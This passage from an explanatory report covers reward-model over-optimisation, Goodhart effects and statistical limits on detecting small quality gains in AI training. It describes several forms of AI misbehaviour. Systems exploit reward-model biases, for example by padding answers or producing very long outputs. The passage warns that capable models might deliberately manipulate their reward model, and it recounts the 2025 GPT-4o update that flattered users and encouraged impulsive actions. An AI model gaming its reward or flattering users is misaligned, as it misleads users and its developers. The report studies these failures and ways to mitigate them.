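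Choi and colleagues also tested PACE's forecasts on real training. They used DPO to train a small language model on 968 pairs of responses chosen by one reward model, then measured improvement with another, so no people were involved. At an average d of 0.04, the trained model gained 0.021, about half of the 0.042 that the idealised reweighting would have produced at the same strength. PACE's forecasts missed the realised gain by 0.017 on average, only slightly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no improvement. The researchers estimated the gain by reweighting 32 existing responses per prompt instead of having the trained model write new ones, so this test is still indirect.

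### Improvements too small to detect

After training, the developer has to test whether the new version is better. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a slightly stricter version of the earlier sample-size rule, with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference instead of 80%. If δ is the new version's win rate minus one half, the developer needs about 2.63/δ² choices. Detecting a win rate of 56% takes about 731 choices.

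This rule can be combined with the earlier calculation. Suppose that quality varies equally within each version, and that judges' impressions are as noisy as single ratings with a reliability of 0.25. If training raises average quality by g standard deviations, Thurstone's formula gives the new version a win rate of Φ(g / √8):

| True improvement, in standard deviations | New version's win rate | Choices needed |
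|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 62% | about 180 |
| 0.5 | 57% | about 530 |
| 0.2 | 53% | about 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | about 13,000 |

A developer can easily confirm one large improvement, but progress often consists of many small changes. If each change adds 0.1 standard deviations and the developer collects 500 choices, the better version will lose the comparison about a quarter of the time, and the developer will discard a useful change. The developer will keep equally small harmful changes just as often.

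Close comparisons are common. Lee found that 17.6% of chatbot pairs with at least 200 votes on the voting site Chatbot Arena had a win rate within ten points of 50%. The same was true of 14.2% of comparisons in a dataset of generated images and 41% in one of computer code, even though the judges could see what happened when the code ran. The chatbot figure may understate how common close pairs are, because pairs with a clear winner tend to get more votes.

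When such a comparison is inconclusive, people may report that the two versions are equally good. Lee argues that they should instead report that the evaluation was too small. Collecting a larger share of the judgments on the most informative prompts helps only if a few kinds of prompt show most of the difference. When the difference is spread thinly across all prompts, Lee proves that no way of allocating the judgments can do much better than sampling prompts in their usual proportions.

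Choosing better test items sometimes helps. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluated 465 language models on 30 benchmarks. It defines a benchmark's signal as how widely scores spread across models, and its noise as how much one model's score fluctuates during training. Some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's items had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full set, and led to better predictions during model development. But an item that separates models well may do so for the wrong reason, such as the length of their answers.

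A model judge could supply 13,000 choices cheaply. Those choices would show which version the judge picks more often, but for an improvement as small as 0.1 standard deviations, even a slight bias in the judge could reverse the result.

### Does ease of training follow ease of checking?

These results help to assess the law Wei proposed in 2025, that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily people can check the results. Subjective qualities don't fully meet two of Wei's five conditions: people must generally agree on what a good solution is, and the check must correlate tightly with quality, which Wei calls low noise.

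The best-of-n formula supports part of the claim, because the gain is proportional to that correlation. It also shows that a quality can be trained with noisy ratings. A rating with a correlation of 0.5 still gives half the possible gain. If judges agree on labels 68% of the time, a developer can match the results of perfect labels by collecting about three times as many. Wei's condition doesn't distinguish random error from bias, since both lower the correlation. But a developer with a correlation of 0.6 can raise it by collecting more labels if the cause is random error, but not if the cause is a bias that all the judges share.

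Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. But Wei also says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks are therefore a poor sample for measuring how much harder it is to train AI on tasks without a clear answer.

Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as preparing an answer key. The nearest equivalent for writing is collecting labels and training a reward model. This makes scoring fast, but developers still need new human judgments to confirm that a higher score means better stories. Wei considers fast iteration critical to progress, and a developer who needs 13,000 human choices to confirm each small improvement can't iterate quickly.

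## What happens when a system is trained hard against an imprecise measure?

According to the best-of-n formula, selecting harder always improves quality, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In practice, a score can keep rising while quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this over-optimisation with Goodhart's law, the adage that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

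Suppose one story in a hundred is bad but contains a phrase that makes a reward model give it top marks. A developer who generates two stories and keeps the one with the higher score has a 2% chance of keeping such a story. With 16 stories the chance is 15%, with 64 it is 47%, and with 500 it is 99%. Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it picks the better of two outputs. The fault would barely lower the model's accuracy on that test, because only about 2% of pairs include one of these stories.

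*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point. When a developer generates several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, the expected quality of that output depends only on how good outputs are at each score rank, and the top ranks count for more as the developer generates more outputs. With 64 outputs, the one kept comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time. A fault in the measure confined to that 1% therefore hardly matters when the developer generates few outputs, but it can decide the result when the developer generates many. Training with rewards also favours high-scoring outputs, and it can lead a model to outputs it would almost never have produced before.

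### Luck, exploitable bias and unfamiliar outputs

Part of the winning story's lead is due to random error. But if quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, as in the best-of-n calculations, the error wastes effort without making the stories worse.

A bias is exploitable if a system can use it to raise its score without improving. For example, if a reward model gives longer answers higher scores, the system can add words without adding information.

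A score can also fail outside the range where anyone checked it. Suppose people compared answers of 100 to 500 words and rightly preferred the longer ones. The reward model may then give its highest score to an answer of 5,000 words. A developer who tested it only on answers of ordinary length would miss this error. Gao and colleagues mention seeing trained models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They also warn that a more capable system might deliberately manipulate its reward model, in which case the trends they measured could no longer hold.

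### Light and heavy tails

Random error alone can lower quality if enormous errors are common enough. A normal distribution has light tails, meaning that extreme values are rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above a normal distribution's mean reach five. If errors are normally distributed, a very high score therefore usually combines good quality with some luck. Extreme errors are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, so a very high score most likely comes from a single extreme error, which is unrelated to quality.

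Suppose half of a model's stories are good and half are bad. Each story's score is 1 if it is good or 0 if it is bad, plus a random error. The table shows how often the highest-scoring story is good for three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace with a scale of 1, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Stories generated | Normal error (light tail) | Laplace error (in between) | Student's t error (heavy tail) |
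|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 86% | 73% | 72% |
| 100 | 94% | 73% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 73% | 54% |

Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when quality is bounded and the error is independent of it. As the number of stories grows, quality keeps improving with normal error, levels off with Laplace error, and eventually falls back to the average of an unselected story with heavy-tailed error. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, quality peaks at 11 stories, even if the error is tripled. A developer who stopped testing at 16 stories could hardly tell the Laplace error from the heavy-tailed one.

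Even normal error can cause a decline if it is larger for bad stories than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of outputs at which the best score among the bad ones catches up with the best score among the good ones:

n ≈ e^(D² / (2 × S²))

D is the difference between the average scores of good and bad outputs, and S is the difference between their standard deviations. If D is 1, the turning point comes at about 3,000 stories when S is 0.25 and at about 23 when S is 0.4. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, this kind of error could make the selected output worse than a random one. A measure that failed in this way could still rank up to 83% of pairs correctly.

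The same reasoning applies to choosing safety research. If a laboratory generated an enormous number of research plans and kept the one people rated highest, heavy-tailed rating errors could leave it with a plan no better than a random one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that errors probably depend on quality, since ambitious plans are probably harder to judge. One reviewer of the essay objects that a plan might also contain superhumanly clever manipulation, which wouldn't behave like random noise.

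### A reward model in place of people

To measure over-optimisation without paying for human judgments at every step, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model compared pairs of responses from a version of GPT-3, and the researchers trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised responses against a proxy and recorded the gold score, which rose and then fell.

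Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. These curves fitted the gold score's gain:

best of n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Broadly, α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reverses it. For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at 0.80 when d is 2, which takes about 150 responses, and falls to 0.53 with 60,000 responses. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

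Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't raise it.

The labels always favoured the response that the gold model scored higher, so they contained no random errors. Over-optimisation still happened, because the proxies had learned the gold model's scoring imperfectly. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. Their experiment leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want, so it may understate the problem for subjective qualities.

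*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these methods as well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gui and colleagues tested whether choosing responses by reward model score lowered accuracy. They used public data on 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and code, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the responses was at least as accurate as the average response. All six exceptions were in code. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two responses, and its accuracy was six percentage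 points lower when choosing among 32. Three others were less accurate than a random choice whenever they chose among two or more responses.

Serious failures therefore seem uncommon when developers select mildly on tasks like these. But a full training run can apply much more optimisation than selecting from 32 responses, and the test can't be repeated on stories because they have no answer key.

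### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025),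 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the launch, the automatic tests generally looked good, and users in a small comparison test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' approval, and it launched the update because of the latter.

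The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear from usage and feedback that the model was not behaving as OpenAI intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It said that such behaviour could raise safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance and risks to mental health. It also said it would add sycophancy tests and block launches over qualitative concerns even when user comparisons looked good.

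### A precise measure of the wrong thing

User ratings are plentiful, so their average can have very little random error. But they measure whether people like an answer when they read it, not whether it helps them. The expert testers' impressions were much less precise but closer to what OpenAI wanted to know.

Suppose 55% of users prefer a new version that is worse for them. About 780 comparisons would probably be enough to detect that preference, and a million would make it certain, but in neither case would the comparisons show that the version is worse. By contrast, if each expert tester has a 60% chance of recognising the better version and their errors are independent, a majority of five testers will be right 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 85%.

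A repeatable but biased measure can still work better than an imprecise measure of the right thing. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the biased score gave a larger gain than a single unbiased rating. But the biased score becomes more dangerous as optimisation gets stronger, because the system has more opportunity to exploit the bias.

The episode is also only weak evidence that testers' hunches are reliable, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine. Blocking every update that feels slightly off could have serious drawbacks, but a hunch is a good reason to look for a fault before launching.

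### Staying near the starting model and stopping early

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the starting model. This mainly guards against unfamiliar outputs by keeping the system close to the kind of text that people judged to train the reward model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

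Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before but very occasionally produce an output with an enormous, mistaken reward. Its average reward would then be very high and its KL divergence tiny, but its outputs would be no better on average. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty leads to better outputs. Best-of-n is less exposed to the heavy-tailed failure because drawing only n samples limits how extreme a score can get. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of rewards.

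Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models looked mostly light-tailed. One was the 7-billion-parameter Starling model, and a Starling model of the same size was among those that made code worse in tests by Gui and colleagues. Light-tailed scores are therefore not enough to show that a reward model is safe to optimise, since its errors may depend on quality.

Stopping early limits the damage from every kind of error but doesn't correct the errors, and the developer has to know when to stop. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose a maximum number of responses and the other half to test it. On the six failing combinations, the limit raised accuracy by about nine percentage points over always using 32 responses. Across all 65, the average improvement was 0.9 points. For stories, a developer would need new human comparisons at several levels of optimisation to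 find the peak.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) avoids the need for such labels by estimating the tail from the scores themselves. It selects boldly when a prompt's scores are light-tailed and more cautiously when they are heavy-tailed. It did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. But scores alone can't reveal a bias, and Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores poorly predicted which reward models would fail.

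### Reward models that disagree

Training several reward models can show where their scores are uncertain. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten models on the same preferences with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman.

The method discourages the system from favouring responses on which the reward models disagree. In its idealised form, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(average reward / variance), where the variance measures that disagreement. The full formula also includes a constant that sets the strength of the effect. Ignoring that constant, a response with an average reward of 2 and a variance of 4 gets a multiplier of 1.6. A response with an average reward of 1 and a variance of 1 gets 2.7, so the method favours the response with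 the lower but more dependable reward.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses, one of which has a very uncertain reward. Optimisation produced a worse result than choosing at random 39% of the time when it ignored the uncertainty, and 0.15% of the time when it took the uncertainty into account. But in this example they knew exactly how uncertain each reward was. They also trained three language models 80 times with each method, and the method that accounts for uncertainty gave more consistent results. Part of its extra safety may come from changing the model less, because their mathematical comparison never allows it a larger change than the other method.

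Disagreement between reward models reveals random error caused by limited data and chance in training. It may also help identify unfamiliar outputs, if the models extrapolate differently. It won't reveal a bias in the preferences used for training, because all ten models learn it, just as panels of model judges share mistakes.

### Weighting raters by reliability

Random error also comes from careless raters. Most training methods treat a pair of responses with a 3–2 vote in the same way as one with a 5–0 vote. In July 2026, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, proposed a method that uses both the votes and each rater's record:

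1. Estimate from the votes which response in each pair is better, or whether they are tied.
2. Estimate how often each rater's votes match those verdicts.
3. Revise the verdicts, giving more influence to reliable raters.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle.
5. Train on the verdicts, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

Huang and colleagues report better alignment than with standard methods. The weighting is fairly gentle, since their formula gives a contested pair at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

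The method assumes that each pair has one true preference and infers a rater's reliability from agreement with other raters. If most raters like flattery, a careful rater who dislikes it will look unreliable. The method can therefore reduce random error while strengthening a bias that most raters share, and it may treat a minority taste as a mistake.

### Stress tests

A developer can look for failures outside the usual range before training starts. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) change the test material in ten ways, which either add noise to users' prompts, such as typos, or vary the style of responses. They then measure how much less confident a reward model becomes in the preferred response.

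Suppose a reward model scores the better story two points higher than the other, which corresponds to 88% confidence under the Bradley-Terry formula. With typos added to the prompt, the difference falls to one point and the confidence to 73%. The model still picks the right story, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no change. The audit divides the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops and checks whether chance could explain the average drop. Zang and colleagues report that the weaknesses they found also affected the results of training.

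These tests can reveal biases and failures on unfamiliar outputs, but only for changes the developer thinks to try. A system under strong optimisation may find others. For example, generators trained to lower Fréchet distances exploited flaws that the fixed feature networks couldn't detect.

### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar outputs is to have people judge them. The developer pauses training, collects comparisons of the current model's outputs, retrains the reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement-learning curve to predict the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance d, the gain in the gold score should increase by:

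β × d × log k

With a β of 0.05 and a d of 10, four rounds would add 0.69 and sixteen would add 1.39. Here, doubling the benefit takes four times as many rounds. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

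In this analysis, repeated rounds don't remove the loss from random error that α captures. They also can't correct a bias in the judges. Users who reward flattery now will probably keep rewarding it, so new thumbs-up ratings would not have fixed the GPT-4o update.
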